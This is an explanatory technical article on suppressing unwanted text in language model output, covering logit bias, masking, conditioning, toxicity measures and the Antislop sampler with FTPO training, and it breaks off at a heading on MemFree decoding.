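# Suppressing unwanted text at a language model's output: word bans, unlikelihood training, guided decoding and contrastive decoding

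## How a language model picks its next word, and where a penalty can act

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one to add to the text. Operators often want to keep certain text out of the output, such as slurs, passages copied from the training data, or phrases that readers have grown tired of. One way to attempt this is to lower the scores of tokens that lead to the unwanted text at the end of the computation, before the selection rule is applied.

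The simplest method is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that the output must not contain. Unlikelihood training instead applies the penalty while the model is being trained. Guided decoding and contrastive decoding use auxiliary models to compute a new penalty at each step, so the penalty depends on the context. These methods differ considerably in how much computation they need and how strongly they suppress text, but they use the same basic arithmetic and have similar problems. Unwanted content reappears in different words, the writing gets worse, and harmless text is sometimes suppressed too.

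### From hidden state to token

The model passes the text so far through a stack of layers and arrives at a vector of internal activations for the latest position, the hidden state. A last layer turns that vector into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

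p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

In a simplified example, only four tokens can follow the text "The film was", and their logits are 2.30 for "terrible", 1.79 for "awful", 1.10 for "weak" and 0 for "fine". The exponentials of these logits are about 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Dividing each by 20 gives next-token probabilities of 0.5 for "terrible", 0.3 for "awful", 0.15 for "weak" and 0.05 for "fine". Adding 7 to all four logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

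A decoding method then uses these probabilities to choose tokens. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, while beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the best-scoring ones. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after removing the unlikely tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, define the two common ways to remove them. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. Both methods then renormalise the remaining probabilities, dividing them by their sum so that they add up to one. In the film example, top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps "terrible" and "awful", whose probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps three tokens, because the first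 two total only 0.8, and drops "fine".

### Where a penalty can enter

A penalty can act earliest in the training loss, the number that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. The usual loss is small when the model gives high probability to the token that actually came next. Welleck and colleagues add a term, −log(1 − p(c)), for each negative candidate c, a token they want the model to produce less often in that position. The term is about 0.69 when p(c) is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p(c) is 0.05, so training pushes hardest against the most probable candidates. The trained model then produces different logits, and text can be generated from it in the usual way.

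A penalty can also act directly on the logits during generation. A logit bias adds a fixed number to a chosen token's logit at every step. A mask sets the logit to minus infinity, which makes the token's probability zero. Guided and contrastive decoding also adjust the logits, but by amounts that change from step to step.

A penalty can also act after the sampler has drawn a token, by rejecting the token if it breaks a rule and having the sampler draw again. This produces the same distribution as a mask but is faster, as Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. A full mask has to check every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, whereas their sampler typically checked two or three. On a pattern-matching task, the time per text fell from 6.91 seconds to 0.13.

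Finally, a program can check the finished text and discard it if it contains something forbidden, but clean texts may be rare. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) estimates that if each token has a chance p of being an error, a text of d tokens is clean with probability (1 − p)^d. Getting one clean text of 200 tokens would then take about seven or eight attempts if p = 0.01, and roughly 28,500 if p = 0.05. A compromise is backtracking, where the program returns to an earlier position after a banned phrase appears and chooses again from there.

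### A ban and a bias at a single step

If we ban "terrible" in the film example, the remaining probabilities, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, add up to 0.5, so renormalisation doubles them to 0.6 for "awful", 0.3 for "weak" and 0.1 for "fine". The ratios between these words don't change, so each gains probability in proportion to what it already had. "Awful", a near-synonym of "terrible", gains 0.3, while "fine" gains only 0.05. Someone who bans "terrible" to get kinder reviews will therefore mostly get other negative words instead.

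OpenAI lets programmers set a logit bias for individual tokens, from −100, which usually bans the token, to 100. Its help page gives the example of a recipe generator for a cook who has no pot. If "pot" is banned, the model might write "saucepan" instead. This substitution suits the cook, and it happens by the same mechanism that turned "terrible" into "awful". Because the bias applies to tokens, it is more complicated to use on a word that consists of several.

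Adding a milder bias b to a token's logit multiplies that token's exponential by e^b, so a bias of −2 on "terrible" reduces its 10 to about 1.35. The total is then 11.35, which gives "terrible" a probability of about 0.12, "awful" 0.53, "weak" 0.26 and "fine" 0.09. Sampling therefore still picks "terrible" about one time in eight. Under greedy search, the bias changes the output only if it drops "terrible" below another token. A bias of −0.5 leaves "terrible" at 6.07, still above the 6 for "awful", but a bias of −0.6 is enough for "awful" to replace it at this position.

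The result also depends on whether the sampler bans a token before or after it cuts the list. If it first cuts to the top two tokens and then bans "terrible", only "awful" is left, so it appears every time. If the ban comes first, the top two are "awful" and "weak", with probabilities 0.67 and 0.33.

### Banning step by step against conditioning on the whole text

When a model picks a single word, a ban leaves the relative probabilities of the permitted words unchanged, but over several words it changes the relative probabilities of the permitted sequences.

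Suppose a text has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the second token is x with probability 0.99 or y with probability 0.01. After B, it is always z. Only x is banned. The mask changes nothing at the first step, so 90% of texts still begin with A. At the second step, the mask removes x, and renormalisation raises the probability of y after A from 0.01 to 1.

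Conditioning instead removes the texts containing x from those the unrestricted model would write, and keeps the rest in their original proportions. *AdapTrack* (2025) states this target as a rule that the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted texts must be the same after the restriction as before it. Before the restriction, "A y" had a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and "B z" had 0.1. Dividing both by their sum, 0.109, gives the last column.

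| Text | Unrestricted model | Mask at each step | Conditioned on no banned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A x (banned) | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| A y | 0.009 | 0.900 | 0.083 |
| B z | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.917 |

So the mask has taken a text that the model would write once in 110 times and made it the usual output.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed the same distortion in a real model. They prompted Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string that ends in 1, which it produces about 90% of the time without constraints. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that begin with 1. Under step-by-step masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model begins with 0 about as often as with 1, and the grammar allows both. After a 0, however, the only string the grammar allows is 00000, which does not end in 1 and to which the model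 assigns a very low probability.

Natural language has dead ends too. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it cannot then finish the word "mortgage". Melcer and colleagues ran a small test of a similar rule, using 25 prompts that asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to write without a given vowel. Masking enforced the rule but caused misspellings, such as "necktube" and "unches" in instructions for tying a tie without the letter "i". Four raters, who did not know which method had produced which text, gave the masked texts an average quality of 3.56 out of 5, against 4.68 for texts written with no restriction. The quality scores ignored the rule, which nearly all the unrestricted texts presumably broke.

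The exact correction multiplies each candidate token's probability, at every step, by the chance that the model would finish without breaking the rule if it continued unconstrained from that token. The results are then rescaled to sum to 1. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. In the toy case it is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, so the products are 0.9 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 1, which rescale to the correct probabilities of about 8% and 92%. A mask in effect rounds every chance above zero up to one. Computing the chance exactly means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as "generally impractical". Every workable method therefore estimates it, and each has some drawback.

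Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, generates a text under the mask, records how much probability the mask removed, and lowers its estimate for the openings that led there. In the toy case, it would have the right answer after one visit to A. Real texts have vastly more openings, and on some of the tasks the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. The correction also didn't reliably help with the task itself. ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on one set of programming problems, but 73% less often on another. In the forbidden-vowel test it needed an average of 321 model calls per token written and kept reaching the limit of 2,000 calls, frequently with only a word or two written. After an error, masking discards only the offending token, while ASAp returns to the beginning. Melcer and colleagues' compromise goes back part of the way, by a random amount.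 It needed 4.2 calls per token, and the raters gave its texts 4.52.

Lipkin and colleagues instead run several weighted partial texts side by side. At each step, the program multiplies each text's weight by the share of probability that the rule allowed, then duplicates high-weight texts and drops low-weight ones. With ten partial texts in the toy example, nine would start with A and weigh 0.01 each after the second step, while the one that starts with B would weigh 1, which again gives A about 8%. Using five partial texts, they raised the share of valid documents in JSON, a data format, from 0.781 to 0.903, while the time per example rose from 3.78 to 10.51 seconds. Accuracy on a planning task rose from 0.18 to 0.528. Two other domains showed no gain, which they attribute to more precise checks that passed a prefix only if some valid ending existed.

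The newest attempt does most of the extra computation before generation. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, draw 1,000 unrestricted texts per grammar, record which are valid, and train a small model to predict validity from the parser's state and the candidate token. During generation they add the logarithm of that prediction to the token's logit. On bit-vector formulas, their logistic regression took 2.52 seconds per text, against 2.97 for plain masking and 16.62 for ASAp. On most grammars it also came much closer than either to the conditional distribution. The result may not carry over to blocklists, because a parser's state contains a lot of information about what can still go wrong, while the comparable state for a blocklist is little more than whether a banned phrase has begun.

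Even a perfect correction would not have helped with the film review. The text there ended after one more word, so masking and conditioning give the same result, and "awful" gets a probability of 0.6 under both. Conditioning restores the model's relative probabilities among the texts without the banned word, so if the most likely of those texts was an insult, it is still the most likely after conditioning.

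### What an edit during decoding leaves alone

A mask or a bias changes the logits after the model has finished its computation for the current position. The weights stay the same, and so does the hidden state at that position, because the logits are computed from it and changing them doesn't affect it. Whatever internal activity made "terrible" the leading candidate is still there when the sampler picks "awful" instead.

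At the next position, the model computes a new hidden state from "The film was awful". This state differs from the one after "The film was terrible" only because the text contains a different token. If the sampler would have drawn "awful" anyway, the ban doesn't change the later hidden states. Özgü and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to match the unmodified model's own distribution, and multiplying each token's probability by a factor is enough to do that.

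Some decoding methods act on more than the model's output probabilities. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) classes a method as decoding-based if it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. This includes PPLM ("plug and play language models"), which uses a classifier's gradients to alter hidden states during generation. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for the plain model. Unlikelihood training is not decoding-based under this definition, because it changes the parameters. Its penalty is calculated only from output probabilities, but the resulting parameter updates can change the hidden states for any text the model later reads.

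### Measuring toxicity, fluency and diversity

Most experiments on suppressing offensive text use the same few measures, several of which come from Gehman and colleagues. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each of four toxicity bands, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, and a model writes 25 continuations of it (10 for PPLM, which needs more compute), each up to 20 tokens long.

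Perspective API, an automated classifier that websites use to moderate comments, scores both prompts and continuations. It counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make people leave the conversation. Gehman and colleagues treat its score, which runs from 0 to 1, as the probability that a text is toxic. The classifier is known to overrate the toxicity of some dialects and of text that mentions minority groups. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to score a new method with the classifier used for the published figures.

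Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more. For OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, Gehman and colleagues found an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. Both figures describe the worst of 25 continuations rather than a typical one. If every continuation had an independent 3% chance of being toxic, 53% of prompts would still yield at least one toxic continuation in 25. A blocklist of swearwords and slurs lowered the two figures only slightly, to 0.48 and 0.43.

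A method could score perfectly by writing nonsense, so experimenters also measure fluency, usually by perplexity. A scoring model reads the text and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) )

If every token received a probability of 0.04, the perplexity would be 25. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar perplexity, 25.45, for continuations by GPT-2 Large, scored by the larger GPT-2 XL. In work on training, perplexity often measures how well the trained model itself predicts text that people wrote instead. Welleck and colleagues use it that way, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those in *DEXPERTS*.

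Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 measure diversity by counting distinct n-grams, or sequences of n successive tokens. They are the numbers of different single tokens, pairs and triples in the 25 continuations, divided by the length of the text. "The film was bad the film was dull" has eight words, five of them different, so its Dist-1 is 0.63. Liu and colleagues' baseline values for GPT-2 Large are 0.58, 0.85 and 0.85. It helps to read these scores alongside perplexity, because a text that repeats one sentence over and over can have a very low perplexity, and nonsense words such as "necktube" and "unches" count as distinct words.

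## Banned words in AI Dungeon and the Antislop experiment

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types what a character does and a language model continues the story. The game ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, and its developer, Latitude, let players ban words from their own adventures. Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, written about six months into GPT-3's beta test, explains how the bans worked. Players banned "suddenly", for example, because they associated it with their character getting killed.

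When a player bans a word, the program searches GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for every token that spells it, with any capitalization and with or without a leading space. For "suddenly", it finds " suddenly" and " Suddenly", which begin with a space, and "Suddenly", which doesn't. It gives each one a logit bias of −100. Lower-case "suddenly" without a space has no token of its own, so GPT-3 can only write it as several tokens.

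The second step deals with words that GPT-3 writes in pieces, such as lower-case "paris", which consists of "par" and "is". The program lowers the probability of the first piece, which also makes other words that start with it less likely. Most common words are unaffected because they have tokens of their own, but Latitude admits that the method may block some acceptable rare words. The game's safe mode used the same technique with ready-made lists. A request could include at most 300 biased tokens, enough for about 100 words if each needs three.

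Latitude also shows how penalising the most likely word changes a sentence. Asked for the capital of France, GPT-3 gave " Paris" a probability of 41% and "par" 13%. A bias of −1 on " Paris" changed these to about 20% and 18%, so greedy search still chose " Paris". With a bias of −10, GPT-3 still gave the correct answer, but in lower case, as "paris". When the programmers penalised "par" as well, it answered "France is a country" and no longer named the capital.

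### Why a ban on tokens is not a ban on words

A word ban can easily miss the version of a word with a leading space, which is a separate token. An example on OpenAI's help page bans both "time" and " time", and GPT-3.5 Turbo then continues "Once upon a" with "midnight dreary", as in Poe's poem. The page's recipe example bans only one token for "pot", so the model can still produce the word's other forms.

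Even when every whole-word token for a word is banned, a model can still build the word from smaller tokens. On OpenAI's developer forum, one user asked GPT-4o to say "Hello World" and banned the two tokens that normally spell it. The model wrote "hello, world!" instead. The user banned those tokens too, and the next answer contained "Hello World" again, with extra spaces around it. The user believed that none of this answer's tokens were banned, but the token for " World" appears in both the ban list and the list of the answer's tokens. The user probably got the second list by running the finished text through a tokenizer, which shows the usual way to split a word and not necessarily the split the model used.

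The user was replying to xiao.lu, who had banned "online", in *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*. GPT-4o mini then summarised a conversation by saying that the customer preferred "an онлайн chat", using the Russian word for "online". Banning all four forms of the English word didn't help, and the replacement varied between runs and was sometimes Korean. Another user banned "experience" and got the word in Korean, Chinese and Spanish. As when "awful" replaced "terrible", the strongest remaining token replaced the banned one, and here it was a translation. Telling the model to answer only in English made no difference, and telling it to identify the language and reply in it turned the whole output into Spanish. xiao.lu couldn't reproduce the problem on other GPT-4o models.

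Inflected forms cause more trouble in languages with many word endings. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) measured this for English-to-Czech translation in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*. They attached lists of forbidden words to the training sentences so that the model would learn to translate without them. To test it, they had the model translate a set of news texts, banned every word that appeared in each translation but not in a human translation of the same text, and had it translate the texts again. In the second translation, 9% of the banned words reappeared in exactly the same form, and 34% reappeared in the same or another form. The method for matching forms was slightly unreliable, recognising only 96% of the words when there was no ban.

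One sentence in their examples had eight banned words. Four reappeared with a different ending, and a fifth reappeared in a variant spelling, "diskuzi" for "diskusi". In another sentence, the model put a quotation mark directly before the banned word. This changed how the tokenizer split the word, so its tokens no longer matched those on the list.

Jon and colleagues tried to close the gap by training a second model on word stems, so that one entry would cover every ending. The total share of banned words that came back rose from 34% to 39%. The share that came back in a different form fell from 25% to 17%, which they present as a partial success, but the share that came back unchanged rose from 9% to 22%. The translations also got slightly worse, falling from 38.5 to 36.9 on BLEU, which scores a translation out of 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human ones.

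They also tested penalties that act only during decoding, banning all the content words of the first translation to force a paraphrase. Subtracting 3 from the score of any token that would complete a banned word still left 30% of those words in the output, and BLEU fell from 46.5 to 26.8. Deleting every candidate translation that contained a banned word reduced the share to 9% but lowered BLEU to 8.7. Banning all the content words of a sentence is an extreme demand. Milder penalties did little harm, but a penalty of 0.2, which gave a BLEU of 46.6, left 89% of the banned words in the output.

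### A list of swearwords against toxic text

Even with better matching, a blocklist can only ban the words on it, and text can be offensive without them. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues banned a public list of swearwords and slurs from GPT-2's output. The ban barely helped with non-toxic prompts and did little better elsewhere. For toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.88 to 0.81, and with no prompt it fell from 0.33 to 0.27.

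A graded penalty worked somewhat better than the blocklist. Gehman and colleagues used labelled texts to learn how strongly each token in the vocabulary was associated with toxic and non-toxic writing, then used these associations to raise the logits of the non-toxic tokens. The chance of toxic output was 0.39 for non-toxic prompts (0.43 with the blocklist) and 0.80 for toxic prompts. Further training on non-toxic documents, which changes the weights, reduced the chance to 0.23 and 0.59 respectively.

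These results come from a small, old model and depend on how Perspective API scores toxicity. But Gehman and colleagues note that the classifier may rely too much on particular words. That should make a word filter look better than it is, so the classifier probably doesn't explain the weak result.

### Stock phrases and the Antislop sampler

Some operators want to ban phrases because they are tired of them. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) use "slop" for the words and phrases that make a text recognisable as a language model's work. To find them, they have a model write 2,000 stories and divide the frequency of each word or phrase by its frequency in human writing. Google's gemma-3-12b used the name "Elara" at 85,513 times the human rate, a ratio that also reflects how rare the name is in human writing. It used "heart hammered ribs" (the count leaves out small words such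 as "against") at 1,192 times the human rate. Many phrases recur across models. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of 67 models.

Their example of a token ban going wrong is "catatonic", which a tokenizer may split into "cat" and "atonic". If the program bans the token "cat", the model can't write "cat" or any other word that begins with that token. If the program bans only "atonic", the model has already written "cat" when the ban takes effect and has to continue with something else. The same kind of problem produced "necktube" in the forbidden-vowel test.

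The Antislop sampler avoids both problems by waiting until the whole phrase has appeared. It works as follows:

1. The model generates a token, and the program stores it together with the probabilities of the alternatives.
2. The program searches the text so far for any pattern on the list.
3. If it finds one, it returns to the position where the pattern began and reduces the probability of the token it chose there.
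4. It draws again at that position, using a filter called min-p. This removes every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely token's.
5. If it draws the same token again, it lets the pattern stand and ignores it in later searches, since otherwise it could loop forever.

This method lowers the probability of "cat" only where the model was about to write "catatonic". The patterns can also be regular expressions, each of which can match many different strings. Paech and colleagues used them to remove sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of a small model, qwen3-4b.

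A setting called ban strength, s, determines the size of the reduction:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

If s is 0, the probability doesn't change. At 0.2 it falls to a hundredth of its original value, and at 1 it falls to a ten-billionth, which is effectively a ban. This is equivalent to adding a logit bias of about −23 times s.

When s is below 1, the ban is soft, and a banned word can still appear where the model has no good alternative. In Paech and colleagues' example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2 and the min-p fraction is 0.1. The model begins "The art of Tapestry". "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. The penalty reduces "Tapestry" to 0.99 × 10^(−2) = 0.0099. "Mural" is still only 0.0005 / 0.0099, or about 5%, as likely as "Tapestry", which is below the 10% min-p threshold. This leaves "Tapestry"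 as the only candidate, so the program writes it.

The arithmetic is right, but the outcome depends heavily on s. If s were 0.3, "Tapestry" would fall to 0.00099, "Mural" would pass the filter, and the program would choose "Mural" about one time in three if no other token qualified. If s were 0.5, "Tapestry" would fall to 0.0000099, too unlikely to pass, and the essay on tapestry weaving would begin "The art of Mural".

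Paech and colleagues tested the soft ban by asking for stories containing a banned phrase exactly three times. With s at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned patterns from ordinary stories but still allowed them fully when the prompt required them. In the tapestry example, the same setting would allow "Tapestry" only about one time in six, so the alternatives to the phrases in this test were presumably much less likely than "Mural".

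### Training the ban into the weights

Backtracking is slow because the model has to write many passages several times. The sampler reduced tokens generated per second by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with a list of 8,000, so a text takes about 25 times as long with the longer list. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, since few people need such long lists, and their program loses extra time by generating text in chunks before checking it.

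They therefore also trained models to avoid the phrases without needing the sampler during generation. Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), changes the model's weights using training data from the sampler. Each time the sampler backtracks, it records the text up to that point, the token that started the banned pattern, and the alternatives that passed the filter. For a story that begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara", and the chosen ones "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

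The training loss has three parts. The first pushes each chosen token c above the rejected token r. If y is a token's logit, the gap is Δ_c = y[c] − y[r], and the loss is a weighted average over the chosen tokens:

L_pref = Σ w_c · log(1 + e^(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c

Here m is the margin by which a chosen token's logit should exceed the rejected token's, and the default is 2. The weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the rejected token "Elara" has a logit of 6, and the chosen tokens "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" have logits of 3, 7 and 8.5. The gaps are −3, 1 and 2.5, which gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. "Nadia" is far below "Elara" and contributes log(1 + e^5), about 5.0, at full weight. "Freya" is ahead by less than the margin and contributes log(1 + e), about 1.3, at half weight. "Isolde" is ahead by more than the margin, so it contributes nothing. The loss is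 the weighted average, (5.0 + 0.66) / 1.5, or about 3.8.

The second part limits how far the chosen and rejected tokens may move from their logits in the original model, y_ref:

L_target = average over chosen and rejected tokens of max(|y − y_ref| − τ, 0)²

Movements smaller than τ are free. If τ were 1, lowering the logit of "Elara" by 4 would cost (4 − 1)² = 9 before averaging, while lowering it by 0.8 would cost nothing. The third part covers the rest of the vocabulary and has no free zone:

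L_nontarget = average over all other tokens of (y − y_ref)²

The total is L_pref + λ_target · L_target + λ_nontarget · L_nontarget, where the two λ values set the strength of the restraints.

Lowering the logit of "Elara" raises the probability of every other token, even if the other logits stay the same. Paech and colleagues therefore apply the restraints to logits instead of probabilities, so that these increases aren't penalized as drift. If they were, training would shift the logits of unrelated tokens to compensate.

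They also varied these safeguards. The default settings removed 84.5% of the banned patterns and kept writing quality at 67.9 out of 100, compared with 67.8 for the original model. When they raised the margin to 16, so that the first term almost never switched off, the model repeated single words and quality fell to 19.6. Removing the second term reduced quality to 39.7. Making it eight times stronger kept quality at 69.7 but removed only 55.9% of the banned patterns.

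### Four methods on one model

The main experiment used gemma-3-12b with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns, and 1,000 outputs per condition. Paech and colleagues compared FTPO and the sampler against a token ban at −100 and against Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO, a widely used method, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts to raise the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. In this experiment, DPO used the same final-token pairs as FTPO, but with only one chosen token in each.

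The token ban did worst. At 8,000 patterns, writing quality fell to 28, and the text was full of repetitions, spelling mistakes and incoherent passages. The bans on phrases may explain this. In the published settings for the list of 2,000, half of the entries are single words and half are phrases of two or three words. If a token ban blocks the first token of each phrase, as Paech and colleagues describe it, a ban on "voice barely whisper" may also stop the model from using the word "voice".

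The sampler removed 100% of the listed patterns, and quality rose slightly above the original model's. A hard ban enforces complete removal, so the quality result is more informative. The table below compares the two training methods. Diversity is a combined measure of varied vocabulary, with the original model set to 100, and the last column gives scores for stories of about 30,000 tokens.

| Model | Patterns removed | Writing quality | Diversity | Long stories |
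|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gemma-3-12b | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 | 47.5 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 97.7 | 49.4 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 81.9 | 34.8 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 | 26.9 |

Paech and colleagues report that DPO lost 6 to 15 points of writing quality, but their scores show losses of 4.8, 9.6 and 13.2. FTPO did better than DPO on either set of figures, and it also did less damage on tests of other abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 0.888, the FTPO models 0.876 to 0.889, and the DPO models 0.847 to 0.864. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, FTPO lost about three points with the shortest list and nothing with the longest. This order is odd and suggests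 that some of the differences are noise.

The comparison is a little unfair to DPO. Training with both methods stopped once the chosen tokens beat the rejected ones in 85% of cases. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO's writing quality dropped sharply once it passed 40%, while FTPO could go to nearly 100% with little loss. Training both to 85% therefore takes DPO well past the point where its quality starts to drop. DPO also has a setting, β, that holds the model closer to its original state at higher values. The main experiment used 0.1. At 1.0, DPO lost less than 1% in quality but removed only 74.7% of the patterns in a list of 1,000, against 94.4% for FTPO.

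FTPO's results also varied between models. With lists of 1,000 patterns, it removed 89.5% from Mistral-Small's output and 66.4% from Llama-3.3-70B's. The Llama model began to repeat itself when FTPO trained several layers, so Paech and colleagues trained only the last one, which turns the hidden state into logits. This version comes closest to a decoding method because it leaves the hidden states for a given text unchanged.

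A software developer's small test on a newer model supports the finding about token bans. In *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words*, Schmalbach had DeepSeek V4 Flash edit eight AI-written articles with and without a bias against typical AI words. A bias of −100 removed all the words, but the model repeated the same text until it reached the length limit. A bias of −8 removed 84 of 264 occurrences, about a third. In one article, "That detail matters because" became "That details why", and another lost the word "appears", which turned a cautious remark into a flat claim. Six of the eight articles were acceptable, compared with seven of the eight edited without a bias.

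Schmalbach also tried prompting GPT-5.6 Sol with a list of 93 words to avoid. Across five articles, the number of listed words fell from 11 to 1, but two articles dropped or changed information, which none did without the list. Both tests used too few articles to establish how common these errors are, but they show that an instruction can also damage a text.

### Whether the writing improved

Language models gave all the quality scores in the *Antislop* experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the short texts and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged the long stories. GPT-5 scored each text for spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. These criteria are good at detecting a model that has broken down, as the token ban and DPO results show. They are less suited to detecting tired phrasing, since a story can be free of mistakes and repetition and still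 consist of clichés. The judge also sees only one text at a time, so it cannot notice that a name like "Elara" recurs across stories, as someone who had read many of them would. Paech and colleagues ask for a replication with human raters.

The suppression figures also count only patterns on the list, so they don't show what replaced the banned phrases. A model that replaced "voice barely above a whisper" with the same new phrase every time would still score 100%. The experimenters expected something like this. Their program can repeat the whole procedure to catch slop that emerges after the first bans, according to a comment in its settings. But the published settings for the list of 2,000 add no new patterns in later rounds, so the list was fixed at the start.

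Some indirect evidence suggests that FTPO didn't simply replace one stock phrase with another. It trains on several alternatives at once, which should spread the probability among them, and diversity stayed within about 5% of the original. But the diversity score measures how varied the words are within a text, so it would miss a new phrase that occurs once in every story. Paech and colleagues also compiled a new list of overused phrases for the FTPO model and compared it with the lists for other models and for human authors. The FTPO model's list was closer to the human lists than any other model's was. This comparison uses the ranking of the phrases, so it shows that the model now overuses different phrases, but not whether it overuses them less. The simplest test would be to report how much more often the model uses the phrases on its new list than human authors do.

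Later work with the same training method gives reason to expect some replacement, though it deals with loops rather than stock phrases. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, which Paech wrote with several colleagues in July 2026, applies FTPO to models that get stuck repeating a passage until they run out of space. The rejected token is the one that starts the first repetition, often "Wait" or "So". In an early version of a small model, training reduced the share of answers with such loops from 10.2% to 1.4%. After a first round, other tokens sometimes started loops in other places, so the developers recommend further rounds. They also stopped training once the chosen tokens were more likely than the rejected one in about 35% of cases, because longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops.

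*Antislop* has since appeared at a machine-learning conference (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2026). The abstract of the conference version repeats the main results, including the 90% reduction for FTPO and the claim that token bans become unusable at 2,000 patterns.

### Which models still accept a logit bias

Developers today can't use AI Dungeon's method with most of OpenAI's recent models. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's technical reference for its chat interface, the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Microsoft, which sells access to the same models, also notes that reasoning models don't take the same settings as its other chat models.

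Schmalbach tested this by sending requests with a logit bias to nine OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 Chat to three versions of GPT-5.6, including Sol. All nine returned errors indicating that they don't support the setting. He also found that the setting is missing from Responses, the interface OpenAI now recommends for new projects, and from Anthropic's Claude interface. He did not test the GPT-6 models.

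The OpenAI models known to accept a bias are older. A programmer's code in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* applies one to a chat version of GPT-5, with a note that it works only at certain sampling settings. OpenAI plans to shut that model down on July 23, 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model in the help page's examples, is due to shut down on October 23, 2026. The forum users tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI has not announced a shutdown date for its main version.

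Support is much wider among models whose weights are public. On July 29, 2026, Schmalbach found 115 models listed as accepting a logit bias on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. They included versions of DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral, as well as GPT-4o. The list was not fully reliable. One provider of a Qwen model rejected every request with a bias, and a provider of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, accepted a bias of −100 but ignored it. Programmers therefore need to test the setting before relying on it, by banning a word the model is certain to use and checking that it disappears.

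Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can change the logits directly in the program that generates the text, without a provider's permission. One version of the Antislop sampler works this way. Another works through a server, if the server returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step, which the sampler needs to go back and choose again.

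## Blocking copied training text with MemFree decoding

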